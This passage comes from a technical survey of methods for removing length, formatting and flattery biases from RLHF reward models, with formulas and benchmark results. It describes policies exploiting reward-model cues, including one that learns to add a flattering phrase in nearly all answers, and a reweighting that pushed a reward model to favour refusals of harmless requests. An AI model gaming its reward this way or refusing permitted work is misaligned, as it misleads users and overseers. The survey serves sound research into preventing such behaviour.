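Correcting for five cues together made both reward models slightly less accurate on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, even though the number of paragraphs was one of the cues. The team suspects that the corrections for different cues interfere with one another.

### Bias tied to the prompt

Votes between answers to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of that prompt's scores. Wang, Shi and colleagues argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this can lead a reward model to prefer a particular format. If every training answer to a request for a technical article is an article, the model can attach a high overall level to the article format as well as to the request. The votes don't correct this, because all the answers compared have the same format.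 It becomes a problem when a policy writes an article in reply to a request for something else.

In one of the team's examples, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technical article higher (−3.01) than an advertisement (−3.15). With the correction, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76.

The correction adds a second output to the network, C(x), which it computes at the last word fragment of the prompt, before reading the answer. The training loss gains the term

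η · [(r(x, winner) − C(x))² + (r(x, loser) − C(x))²],

which makes C(x) approximate the average score of answers to that prompt. The corrected score is r(x, y) − C(x).

This method doesn't correct a finished reward model, because the extra output and the reward model train together. Subtracting C(x) alone couldn't have changed the order in the example, because C(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. The new order must come from the added term in the loss, which also pulls the scores themselves towards a common level for each prompt. The subtraction does make training steadier, since prompts with generally high scores no longer dominate the updates. GRPO already gets much of that benefit by subtracting each prompt's mean score.

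In tests with Llama 2 7B, the added term reduced accuracy from 89.7% to 74.0% on a benchmark's easier chat prompts and from 41.9% to 34.4% on the harder ones. Combining the method with a separate output for length avoided most of this loss, giving accuracies of 88.2% and 45.4% at the team's default settings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that removing the bias without losing accuracy remains an open problem.

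### Choosing a correction

| Correction | Data needed | Access to the network | Cues handled | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | None, but α needs tuning | None | Length | RewardBench: +2.2 points on average, −1.8 at worst |
| Weighted regression | A few hundred scored answers, no labels | None | Any countable cue; tested on length and formatting | RewardBench: +2.9 on average, −1.0 at worst |
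| Projection | Pairs that differ in the cue | Last layer | One direction per cue; works for length and hedging, fails for agreement | RewardBench 2: −0.8 on average for length |
| SteerRM | At least 100 formatted and plain pairs, plus a ready-made autoencoder | First ten layers | Markdown; small test on politeness | RM-Bench: about +0.5 on average, −1.0 on Normal |
| CIRM | 500 labelled pairs | Individual neurons | Five at once | RewardBench: +0.1 to +0.2 |
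| Prompt-template calibration | The original votes and a new training run | Full | Format linked to the prompt | Easier chat prompts: −15.7 when used alone |

The last column mixes results from different benchmarks and reward models, so readers can't use it to rank the methods. A gain on RewardBench also partly reflects a preference for short answers.

Developers who can see only a model's scores can use only the penalty or the regression. The regression is the better choice when a model clearly rewards length too much, provided that they check the result among answers to the same prompt and reduce the correction if it goes too far. Both methods are risky for a model like the Allen Institute's, which already scores padded correct solutions too low. Projection suits that case better because it takes its direction from pairs with roughly the same content.

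## Can the training data be changed so that the cues are not learned?

Developers who can retrain a reward model can change the preference data that led it to reward length and style, instead of correcting the finished model. They can remove pairs, add new ones or give some pairs more weight than others. The retrained model needs no further correction when it scores answers.

### Discarding pairs to balance length

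The oldest approach is to discard pairs until longer answers win as often as shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues tried this in 2023. For example, if the winner was about 20 tokens longer in 600 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 400, they would drop 200 of the 600. On WebGPT, balancing changed the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but it also cut accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

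Balancing discards only pairs in which the longer answer won, and in some of them it won because it explained more. Dropping a third of the longer answers' wins at random multiplies their odds of winning by two thirds, which lowers their scores by ln(1.5) = 0.41 points. If voters had given longer answers an undeserved lead of 0.41 points, balancing removes exactly that lead. But if voters had ignored length and the longer answers had won on quality, a reward model that would otherwise have measured quality perfectly would now score them 0.41 points too low. This may be why the correlation on WebGPT ended up slightly below zero.

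Some of the lost accuracy may be harmless, since the test votes also favour longer answers. Balancing lowered accuracy by only three points in the later test by Bu and colleagues, so it doesn't have to ruin a reward model.

### Adding pairs that contradict the cue

Adding pairs to the training data keeps all the original votes. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this without any new text, based on a causal argument. An answer's relevance depends on the prompt, but its length and formatting stay the same under any prompt. If only the prompt-dependent part should decide a vote, then moving two answers to an unrelated prompt should remove the preference between them.

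They use this to build two kinds of pair from existing data. A neutral pair combines a prompt with two answers to other prompts. Neither answer is relevant, so the reward model should give each a 50% chance of winning. A cross-prompt pair combines an answer written for the prompt with one written for a different prompt, and the relevant answer is always labelled the winner. If the user asked about pruning roses, a short answer on that topic should beat a long, neatly formatted one about tax.

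Training with these pairs raised the accuracy of a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B from 80.6% to 84.2% on the original RewardBench. The method doesn't require anyone to name the cue in advance. However, a large network could learn to ignore style when both answers are off topic but still reward it when both are relevant. The gain on RewardBench doesn't rule this out, because that benchmark doesn't separate style from correctness.

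Bharadwaj and colleagues instead target one feature at a time. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset used to train their reward models, structured answers beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat those without it 54.4% of the time. To counter such an imbalance, they find pairs in which neither answer has the feature and ask GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. They then train the reward model further to prefer the original winner over the altered loser, mixing in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena so that the new data isn't too unusual.

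On average, the gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. The models disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time on average, down from 39.4%, but nearly all of that improvement came from two features.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
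| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

The average score on RewardBench barely changed. The reward models had not favoured the two features that got worse any more than people did, so training against them was an overcorrection. Every added pair trains the model against the feature, and nothing in the loss stops the correction at the right point.

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, the longer one won 600 times. Adding 200 pairs in which the shorter of two equally good answers wins brings the totals to 600 each and removes the longer answer's score advantage. Adding 400 such pairs instead gives the longer answer a penalty of ln(800/600) = 0.29 points.

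*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) tries to calibrate the added bias to cancel the existing one, which works only if an assumption about the existing bias holds. Cancelling the average style difference between winners and losers also doesn't remove the other main cause of the problem, which is the weight that style gains from being correlated with quality.

Training against one cue may also lead the model to rely on another. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained against several features at once, and disagreement still fell for length, jargon and vagueness, without a loss of general accuracy.

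### Ties with a random winner

Tie training, proposed by Moya and colleagues, avoids having to choose the direction of the correction. A tie is a pair of answers that are equally good but differ in style. The method records one of the two at random as the winner and adds the pair to the training data as an ordinary vote.

To see why this works, suppose that a reward model's score is a weighted sum,

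score = v · quality + w · style.

The two answers in a tie have the same quality, so the difference between their scores is w · d, where d is the difference in style. The weight on quality, v, has cancelled out. Averaged over the two possible winners, the loss on the tie is

loss = −½ log σ(w · d) − ½ log σ(−w · d),

and its slopes are

- with respect to v: 0
- with respect to w: ½ · d · tanh(w · d/2).

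Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. A tie therefore has no direct effect on the weight on quality, and it stops affecting the weight on style once the model gives the two answers equal scores.

If a reward model scores the longer of two tied answers 0.41 points higher, it predicts a 60% chance that the longer answer wins. When a coin flip decides the label, training raises this lead in proportion to 0.4 if the longer answer is labelled the winner, and lowers it in proportion to 0.6 if it is labelled the loser. The two labels are equally likely, so the lead shrinks on average. At a lead of zero, both pushes are 0.5 and cancel out on average. If the model penalises length, the average push is upwards, so training on ties reduces a length bias in either direction.

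Adding ties doesn't completely remove the preference for longer answers while the original votes are still in the data. Adding 1,000 ties to the 1,000 votes in the example gives the longer answer about 1,100 wins out of 2,000, and its lead falls from 0.41 to 0.20. Adding 9,000 ties reduces it to 0.04. Ties also help when the model gives weight to style because style is correlated with quality. In the earlier example, the model couldn't recognise correct answers, and the correct answer was the longer one in 700 of 1,000 pairs. Adding 1,000 ties to those pairs would lower the weight on length from 0.85 to 0.41.

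For small score differences and certain simplifying assumptions about the style features, Moya and colleagues prove a general limit:

remaining share of the style weight ≤ a · S / (a · S + (1 − a) · T).

Here a is the share of ordinary votes in the data, and S and T are the average squared style differences in the votes and the ties, respectively. If there are as many ties as votes and their style differences are similar, at most half the weight remains, as in the example. If ties make up only a quarter of the data but their average squared style difference is five times as large, at most 37.5% remains. A few ties with large style differences can therefore reduce the weight as much as many ties with small ones.

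The hotel experiment described earlier, in which irrelevant details correlated with quality, fits this pattern. The figures for low-contrast ties come from the team's post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*.

| Training data | Correct choices while the correlation holds | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary votes | 92% | 74% | 64% |
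| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both sets of ties were the same size, so extra data alone doesn't explain the advantage of the high-contrast ties. Oddly, the model trained on the high-contrast ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed. We would expect it to do worse with the correlation reversed if it still rewarded the irrelevant details. If it had learned to penalise them, it should have done worse while the correlation held. The improvement over ordinary votes is large on both tests, but a smaller weight on style doesn't fully account for the results.

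In the experiment with a small neural network, making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy on reversed data from about 25% to about 70%. The benefit appeared only with large training sets, because sampling error hid it in small ones.

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO training can make models worse. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this for both translation and summarisation in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. The models did not get worse when the researchers labelled the pairs as ties and used a voting model with a third outcome for them. The researchers wanted to make use of ties, not remove a style cue, so their pairs may have had little of the contrast that tie training depends on.

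### What counts as a tie

Tie training does not specify how to find answers that are equally good. Moya and colleagues suggest that developers edit the cue directly if they know what it is. If they only have a list of suspected cues, they can rewrite answers to vary each one while preserving the content. If they don't know what the cue might be, they can combine answers across prompts, much as RRM does. A tie with a randomly chosen winner has the same loss, on average, as one of RRM's neutral pairs, which have a 50% target.

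Ties need not be exactly equal in quality, and the hotel experiment used near-ties. In its post, the team argues against having a judge pick the slightly better answer instead of choosing at random, because style is most likely to sway a judge when the answers are nearly equal. If the judge leaned towards the longer answer in such pairs, training on those choices would strengthen the bias it was meant to remove.

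The post also compares ties with pairs chosen so that the better answer has less of the cue. These pairs reduce the bias more per example, but only for cues that developers can name and measure. A varied set of ties can also weaken cues that nobody has thought of, if the tied answers happen to differ in them.

A developer who labels pairs of answers as ties is choosing which preferences the reward model will lose. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people usually preferred the version of an answer with a list, so treating those pairs as ties would teach the model to ignore something readers valued. Training on ties makes a model less sensitive to a cue that the developer has already judged irrelevant, but it doesn't show that the judgement is right.

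### Choosing the most useful ties

The slope of the tie loss shows that some ties are more useful than others. A tie on which the model is already indifferent changes nothing, and the effect grows with the gap between the two scores. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. Train a model on the ordinary votes alone.
2. Use it to score both answers in every candidate tie.
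3. Keep the ties with the largest gap between the scores, in either direction.
4. Train a new model on the ordinary votes plus the selected ties, with a random winner for each.

A large gap doesn't guarantee a useful tie. When there are several style cues, correcting one can change the weights on others, and a tie can even increase the total reliance on style. The exact effect depends on how the whole loss responds to changes in the weights, which takes a lot of computation to work out for a large network. The researchers prove that if style differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the votes, picking the ties with the largest gaps is the best rule that uses only the gaps. The expected benefit of a tie with gap m is then proportional to m · tanh(m/2).

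They tested the rule on two tasks with Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model trained with DPO. The first task was a new version of the hotel task with seven irrelevant details. The second used pairs of safe and unsafe answers in which the safe answer was always preferred. The researchers inserted up to eight blue diamond emojis into each answer, and in training the safe answer nearly always had more of them. Each tie paired a safe answer containing diamonds with the same answer without them. The table shows accuracy when the test data reversed the correlation.

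| Task | 500 ties chosen at random | 500 ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. A more computationally demanding method that estimated each tie's full effect performed about the same on hotels and slightly worse on emojis.

High accuracy on reversed data could also mean that the model had learned to prefer the opposite style. To check for this, the researchers ran tests in which style was unrelated to quality. In one, a small neural reward model trained on synthetic data was right 73.8% of the time with 500 selected ties and 71.1% with 500 random ones. They also measured the average squared score gap on new ties, which would be zero for a model that ignored style. It was 2.77 for the model trained without ties, 1.49 with 500 random ties and 0.82 with 500 selected ones.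 When the researchers added all 2,000 available ties, accuracy on data like the original votes fell only from 83.7% to 82.8%.

These experiments used controlled edits that left the relevant content alone. With real text, selecting the pairs with the largest score gaps could pick out faulty rewrites. If a rewrite accidentally introduces a factual error and the reward model gives it a lower score for that, the pair will have a large gap and look like an especially useful tie. Training on it with a random winner would teach the model to ignore the error, so developers would need to check the selected pairs more carefully than the rest. Moya and colleagues also leave open how many ties to add and how to make reliable ones from natural preference data.

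### Reweighting the pairs already in the data

Patterning changes only how much each existing pair counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues apply it to a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset. RM-Bench's Easy split, where style favours the right answer, and its Hard split, where it favours the wrong one, define the bias. The method works as follows:

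1. Train a reward model on the ordinary data.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the network, all of which still fit the training data fairly well. Record each copy's loss on every training pair and on each split of RM-Bench.
3. Work out how each pair's loss varies with the loss on each split across the copies.
4. Choose a target, such as a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard, and find the smallest changes in the pairs' weights that should produce it.
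5. Train a new reward model with those weights.

Step 3 relies on a result from statistical physics, which links a system's response to a small disturbance to its natural fluctuations. Here it becomes

response of a split to a pair = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss).

Cov is the covariance across the copies, which is positive if the two quantities tend to rise and fall together. A negative response means giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on that split. Suppose a long answer won a vote only because of its length. Copies of the network that favour length will predict this vote well, and they will also do well on Easy and badly on Hard. Patterning therefore gives the pair less weight.

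The calculation gave 5.3% of the pairs a negative weight. The researchers swapped the winner and loser in these pairs and used the absolute value of each weight. The table shows accuracy before and after patterning.

| Prompts | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Maths | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
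| Harmful requests, to refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Harmless requests, to answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| **Overall** | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

Overall, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard, fell by 14.0 on Easy, and fell by 1.4 on RewardBench 2. On chat, a 61-point gap between Easy and Hard nearly disappeared. Chat accuracy hardly changed on Normal, where the two answers have the same style, so the model had stopped relying on style without getting better at spotting errors. On code, the method had almost no effect.

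The worst side effect was on harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, where accuracy fell by 44.1 points on Easy and 16.8 on Normal. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, the researchers could look for the cause in the training data. They found 2,112 pairs in which a refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had negative weights. A negative weight swaps a pair's labels, so patterning was training the model to prefer the refusal in those cases, even though the longer answer was better, as it often is on prompts that call for a full reply.

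When the researchers set the weights of these pairs back to 1, the losses shrank to 13.3 points on Easy and 4.5 on Normal. The overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points, slightly more than before, and the loss on RewardBench 2 didn't change. The version with a separate target for each type of prompt, described earlier, also avoided most of the damage.

Patterning does more than give less weight to pairs with long winners. The correlation between a pair's weight and how much longer the winner was is only −0.23. A reward model trained with weights based on length alone did better on Hard than on Easy, and it lost much more accuracy on RewardBench 2.

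RM-Bench was both the target and the test, so the 14.2-point gain shows that patterning can change the results it is aimed at. It is weaker evidence that the model would ignore style on a different set of answers. RewardBench 2 is more independent, but the researchers looked at its results when choosing the target and the strength of the correction, so the true loss may be slightly larger than the measured 1.4 points.

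The weights also worked for other models from the same family. Wang and colleagues reused the weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B to train three more reward models. The figures are changes in percentage points.

| Model trained with the weights | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (original) | −14.0 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
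| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

The weights reflect a property of the data that affects all three Gemma models but affects Llama much less. Reusing the weights is valuable because calculating them took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips. By comparison, SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features in a finished model, raised a Llama reward model's Hard score by 9.2 points without retraining.

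### Curation on a large scale

Developers of leading reward models mostly collect far more data and filter it. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu, Zeng and colleagues selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. People checked a smaller set of preferences, and language models filtered the rest using those judgements as a guide. The selected set is more than 300 times the size of the dataset that Wang and colleagues reweighted.

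On RM-Bench's Hard split, the Llama 3.1 8B version scores about 40 points higher than its 2024 predecessor. No method that reweights or edits a small dataset has produced a gain nearly as large. The model also gained about 20 points on the Normal split, which suggests that much of the progress came from recognising right answers more reliably. That improvement alone makes style less useful for predicting votes. In the earlier example of a model that identified the correct answer 90% of the time, raising that to 99% would increase the weight on its own verdict from 2.20 to 4.60, and length would rarely change the outcome.

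The comparison can't separate the effect of removing biased pairs from the effect of having more and better data. Few developers could repeat the process, because checking preferences on this scale is expensive. The Skywork-V2 models' bias against padded solutions in the maths test suggests that curation can also overcorrect. Adding more pairs in which short answers win would make that bias worse. Training on ties between concise and padded versions of the same solution should reduce it, but the published tests of this method all start from models that favour the cue.

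## Can the reward model be built to separate quality from style?

Developers can also keep the votes as they are and change the reward model, or the loss that trains it, so that quality and length end up in separate parts, then score answers with the quality part alone. Because votes don't show how much of an answer's lead comes from its length, every design needs an extra rule for dividing the credit between length and quality. That rule determines how much real quality the correction removes along with the effect of length.

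### A small model that absorbs the length signal

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together and multiplied their outputs, an early design called a product of experts. Multiplying two strengths in the Bradley-Terry model amounts to adding the two scores, so the loss on a vote is

loss = −log σ([m(winner) + b(winner)] − [m(loser) + b(loser)]),

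where m is the score from a large main model and b the score from a small bias model. After training, the researchers discarded the bias model and used m alone.

Suppose again that the longer of two equally good answers wins 600 of 1,000 votes. The loss depends only on the sum of the main model's and bias model's scores, so it is equally low whether the bias model supplies the whole 0.41-point lead and the main model none, or the reverse. To get the bias model to account for length, the researchers made it bad at almost everything else. It had 560 million parameters against the main model's 7 billion, learned in larger steps, and received text blurred by random noise, which obscures an answer's meaning but not its length.

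On HH-RLHF, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for a reward model built from BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for one built from LLaMA. Accuracy with BLOOMZ stayed at about 67%, and the bias model alone predicted almost 67% of the votes in the same comparison. Always picking the longer answer is right for only about 58% of pairs in a version of this dataset, so the bias model had learned much more than length. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces length bias without eliminating it.

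### Two outputs on one network

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) specifies in the loss which part of the model should track length. One network has two output layers, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, and training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

- vote loss: −log σ([r_Q(winner) + r_L(winner)] − [r_Q(loser) + r_L(loser)])
- length loss: |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)
- orthogonality loss: |w_Q · w_L|

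Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of training answers, and w_Q and w_L are the weights that the two output layers apply to the network's last activations. The length loss is lowest, at −1, when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with length. The orthogonality loss discourages the two layers from using the same direction in the activations. Developers drop r_L after training.

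In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, policies trained on r_Q outperformed policies trained with a length penalty at the same answer length. In the WebGPT test by Bu and colleagues, the reward model's accuracy fell by about four points, although the correlation between its scores and answer length nearly disappeared.

Scores can also still depend on length when the correlation is near zero. Each training batch mixes answers to many prompts, so ρ is a pooled correlation. Training can bring it to zero by equally lowering the scores of all answers to prompts that attract long ones, which doesn't affect the vote loss and leaves the bonus for length within each prompt. The correlation can also be near zero when the relation isn't a straight line, such as when scores rise with length and then fall.

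### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, address the straight-line problem with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Suppose we sort the training answers into two bins, short and long. The discrepancy between the scores in the two bins is

MMD = max over f of (average of f(r) in the short bin − average of f(r) in the long bin)²,

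where f ranges over a large set of smooth functions of the score r. Some of these functions pick up a difference in average score, while others pick up a difference in spread. If all short answers scored 0 and long ones scored −1 or +1 equally often, the averages would match, but a function that grows with distance from zero would separate the bins. With a suitable set of functions, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

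With more than two bins, the penalty adds up the discrepancies between all pairs of bins m and m′:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) + λ · Σ MMD(bin m, bin m′).

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. The unconditional version puts all answers into the bins. The conditional version applies the penalty separately to winning and losing answers.

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, voters always choose the correct answer, which is the longer one 700 times. A perfect reward model gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1. The longer answers then average 0.4 and the shorter ones −0.4, so the unconditional penalty penalises the perfect model as if it were biased. Shifting the scores to equalise the averages would cut the lead of a longer correct answer from 2 points to 1.2 and raise the lead of a shorter correct answer to 2.8. The conditional penalty does not penalise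 the perfect model, because all winners score +1 and all losers −1 whatever their length.

A test on flattery fits this reasoning. In 80% of the training pairs, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the correct answer, and in the other 20% they added it to the wrong one. They trained reward models from Llama 3 8B on these pairs, then trained policies against those reward models. With an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 93% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 63% and the conditional one to 20%. The unconditional penalty conflicted with the votes because the phrase usually accompanied a correct answer.

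In another test, the training data linked positive reviews with a particular topic, such as food. On Yelp reviews, both versions raised the policy's accuracy at labelling sentiment from 59–79% to at least 94%. On film reviews, the unconditional version raised it from about 74% to 88%, but the conditional version lowered it to 59%. Wang and colleagues leave explaining this result to future work.

For length, they trained on preferences between answers to Alpaca prompts and compared their method with an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. At a given answer length, policies trained with either version of the MMD penalty tended to beat the starting model more often than policies trained with the length penalty did. The researchers also had the reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt. Shorter answers ranked higher when λ was larger, so the MMD penalty did change comparisons within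 a prompt.

Their formal goal is counterfactual invariance, meaning that an answer would keep its score if only its length changed. They note that matching the distributions is necessary for this under their causal assumptions, but not sufficient. A score could rise with length on some prompts and fall with it on others, and still have the same distribution in every bin.

### Removing length from the activations

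Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, criticise the MMD penalty for pushing together the scores of answers that really differ. Their method, DIR, restricts the activations from which the network computes the score. It uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero only if they are independent. The aim is to maximise

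I(predicted vote; prompt and answers) − λ · I(predicted vote; c),

where c records whether the winner was longer or shorter than the loser. The predicted vote can't reveal more about c than the activations do, so it is enough to limit the information in the activations.

Mutual information is hard to compute exactly, so the researchers train a small classifier q to guess c from d, the winner's last activations minus the loser's. The reward model's loss is then, in simplified notation,

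loss = vote loss + λ · average over i of [log q(cᵢ | dᵢ) − average over j of log q(cⱼ | dᵢ)].

The first term in the brackets is the log probability that the classifier gives to the right label for pair i. The second is the average log probability it gives, for the same pair, to the labels of all pairs j in the batch. Suppose the winner is longer in half the pairs. If the classifier always gives the right label a probability of 80%, the penalty is log 0.8 − ½(log 0.8 + log 0.2) = 0.69. If it can only guess, at 50%, the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier has less information about the label.

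The method has two advantages over ODIN's penalty. The classifier can detect nonlinear relations, and it always compares two answers to the same prompt, so shifting all the scores for a prompt together can't satisfy it.

The team trained a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B on about 80,000 Skywork pairs. The preferred answers in this dataset are shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt), yet an ordinary reward model's scores still had a 0.53 correlation with length on RM-Bench. DIR reduced the correlation slightly, to 0.47, the lowest of the methods compared. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect the extra information in RM-Bench's longer answers.

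Raising λ from 1 to 10 had a much stronger effect. Accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split rose from 47.9% to 64.4%, while accuracy on Easy fell from 88.9% to 74.9% and on Normal by 2.3 points. Accuracy on the original RewardBench also dropped substantially, which the researchers call over-correction. The strong penalty more likely removed information about quality from the activations than made the model favour the plainer style. The model still scored ten points higher on Easy than on Hard, and relying less on length should have helped on RewardBench, where correct answers tend to be shorter.

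DIR worked better on formatting. The team followed the method of Zhang and colleagues, adding small numbers of pairs in which the winning answer was the one with bold text or a list. An ordinary reward model preferred the bold version in 89% of test pairs and the version with a list in 92.5%. DIR reduced these figures to 51% and 52%. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% on one of four RewardBench sections and rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points on the others. Deleting the biased examples also removed nearly all of the model's preference for either format, but it reduced accuracy on all four sections.

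The team also penalised length and flattery together, using a classifier for each. The test for flattery added an agreeable phrase to losing answers.

| Penalty during training | Correlation with length | Accuracy when wrong answers flatter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 82.6% |
| Length only | 0.42 | – |
| Flattery only | – | 88.6% |
| Both | 0.44 | 84.4% |

Each correction was weaker when combined than when used alone, but both biases were still smaller than in the ordinary model. Li and colleagues point out that the combined version also had the highest average score on RM-Bench.

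### Separating the activations without naming a cue

All the penalties so far require developers to name the cue. CausalRM, from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tries to avoid this. An encoder turns the last activations h into two lists of numbers, z_c for whatever determines the vote and z_n for everything else. The score uses only z_c. An additional output layer, the adversary, tries to predict votes from z_n. Training minimises the following objective over the reward model while maximising it over the adversary:

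L_vote + λ₁ · KL_c + λ₂ · L_rebuild + λ₃ · KL_n − λ₄ · L_adv.

- L_vote is the usual vote loss, using the score computed from z_c.
- KL_c and KL_n measure how far z_c and z_n depart from random noise, which limits the information each can carry.
- L_rebuild is the squared error when a decoder reconstructs h from z_c and z_n together, so that the encoder doesn't simply throw information away.
- L_adv is the adversary's own vote loss. The adversary tries to make it small, while the encoder tries to make it large by removing anything that predicts votes from z_n.

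The team trained one reward model for dialogue on HH-RLHF, starting from Qwen2.5 7B, and one for maths on pairs of solutions, starting from Qwen2.5-Math 7B. With CausalRM, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 72.3% on dialogue and from 67.9% to 70.1% on maths. It also rose by 2.6 points in both areas on datasets unlike the training data, but fell from 60.2% to 58.4% on one harder maths set. The ordinary maths model gave longer correct solutions lower scores, while CausalRM's average score hardly varied with length.

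This objective does not separate quality from a style cue that predicts votes. If voters tend to prefer long answers, encoding length in z_c lowers L_vote, and the adversary pushes length out of z_n. We would therefore expect the score to still depend on length.

One of the team's tests goes against this expectation. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of winning answers and 20% of losing ones in the training data, so when only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer won about 94% of the time. On test pairs where winners and losers were equally likely to have it, the ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data. CausalRM's was only 1.7 points lower. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits the information in the activations but doesn't divide them, lost 4.0 points, so that limit may provide most of the protection. Yang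 and colleagues show that CausalRM can resist a short, fixed phrase, but length is harder to isolate because it often accompanies real differences in content.

### A learned curve for length

Zhao and colleagues keep ODIN's correlation penalty but replace length with a learned curve. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the length bias in the votes.
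2. Train a small network that sees only an answer's length and outputs a number, g(length). Its loss is −|ρ(r, g)|, so it learns the curve that best matches the reward model's scores.
3. Train the reward model further on L_vote + |ρ(r, g)|, holding g fixed. Every eight steps, switch between this and updating the curve, because the bias changes as training proceeds.

ρ measures only linear relationships, but g can be a nonlinear function of length. If no such function correlates with the scores, the average score is the same at every length. The locally weighted regression described earlier aims for the same result but corrects the scores after training.

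The fitted curve rose steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token that suits the steep part would therefore lower the scores of long answers too much. The table gives accuracy on HH-RLHF for all pairs, and separately for pairs in which people preferred the longer or the shorter answer.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: all | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred | Gemma 2 9B: all | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred |
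|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

With Gemma, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 33 points to 3, and overall accuracy rose by almost one point. ODIN closed much less of the gap on this dataset, although it had nearly eliminated the correlation on WebGPT. These results are better evidence than a pooled correlation because both answers in a pair share a prompt.

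FiMi-RM also did well when Zhao and colleagues used the Qwen reward models to choose the best of eight answers. The average length of the chosen answers fell from 148 tokens to 125, and the length-controlled win rate against the starting model rose from 68% to 73%. ODIN chose shorter answers, averaging 115 tokens, but had a lower win rate of 71%.

### A length effect that depends on the prompt

FiMi-RM's curve is the same for every prompt. The adaptive method of Bu and colleagues lets the effect of length vary, because suppressing it everywhere raises the error rate on prompts where people want a fuller answer. They add a third output to ODIN's two, which uses only the prompt:

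r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + a(x) · r_L(x, y).

The number a(x) sets how much length counts for prompt x. If r_L rises by one point per 100 words, then a(x) could be 0.3 for a proof, zero for a simple factual question and negative for a request for one sentence. The full loss is

L_vote + λ₁ · L_heads + λ₂ · L_length + λ₃ · L_orth.

L_vote is the vote loss on the combined score. L_heads also trains r_Q and r_L to predict the votes separately. L_length and L_orth are ODIN's length and orthogonality losses. Unlike ODIN, the method keeps the length output when it scores answers.

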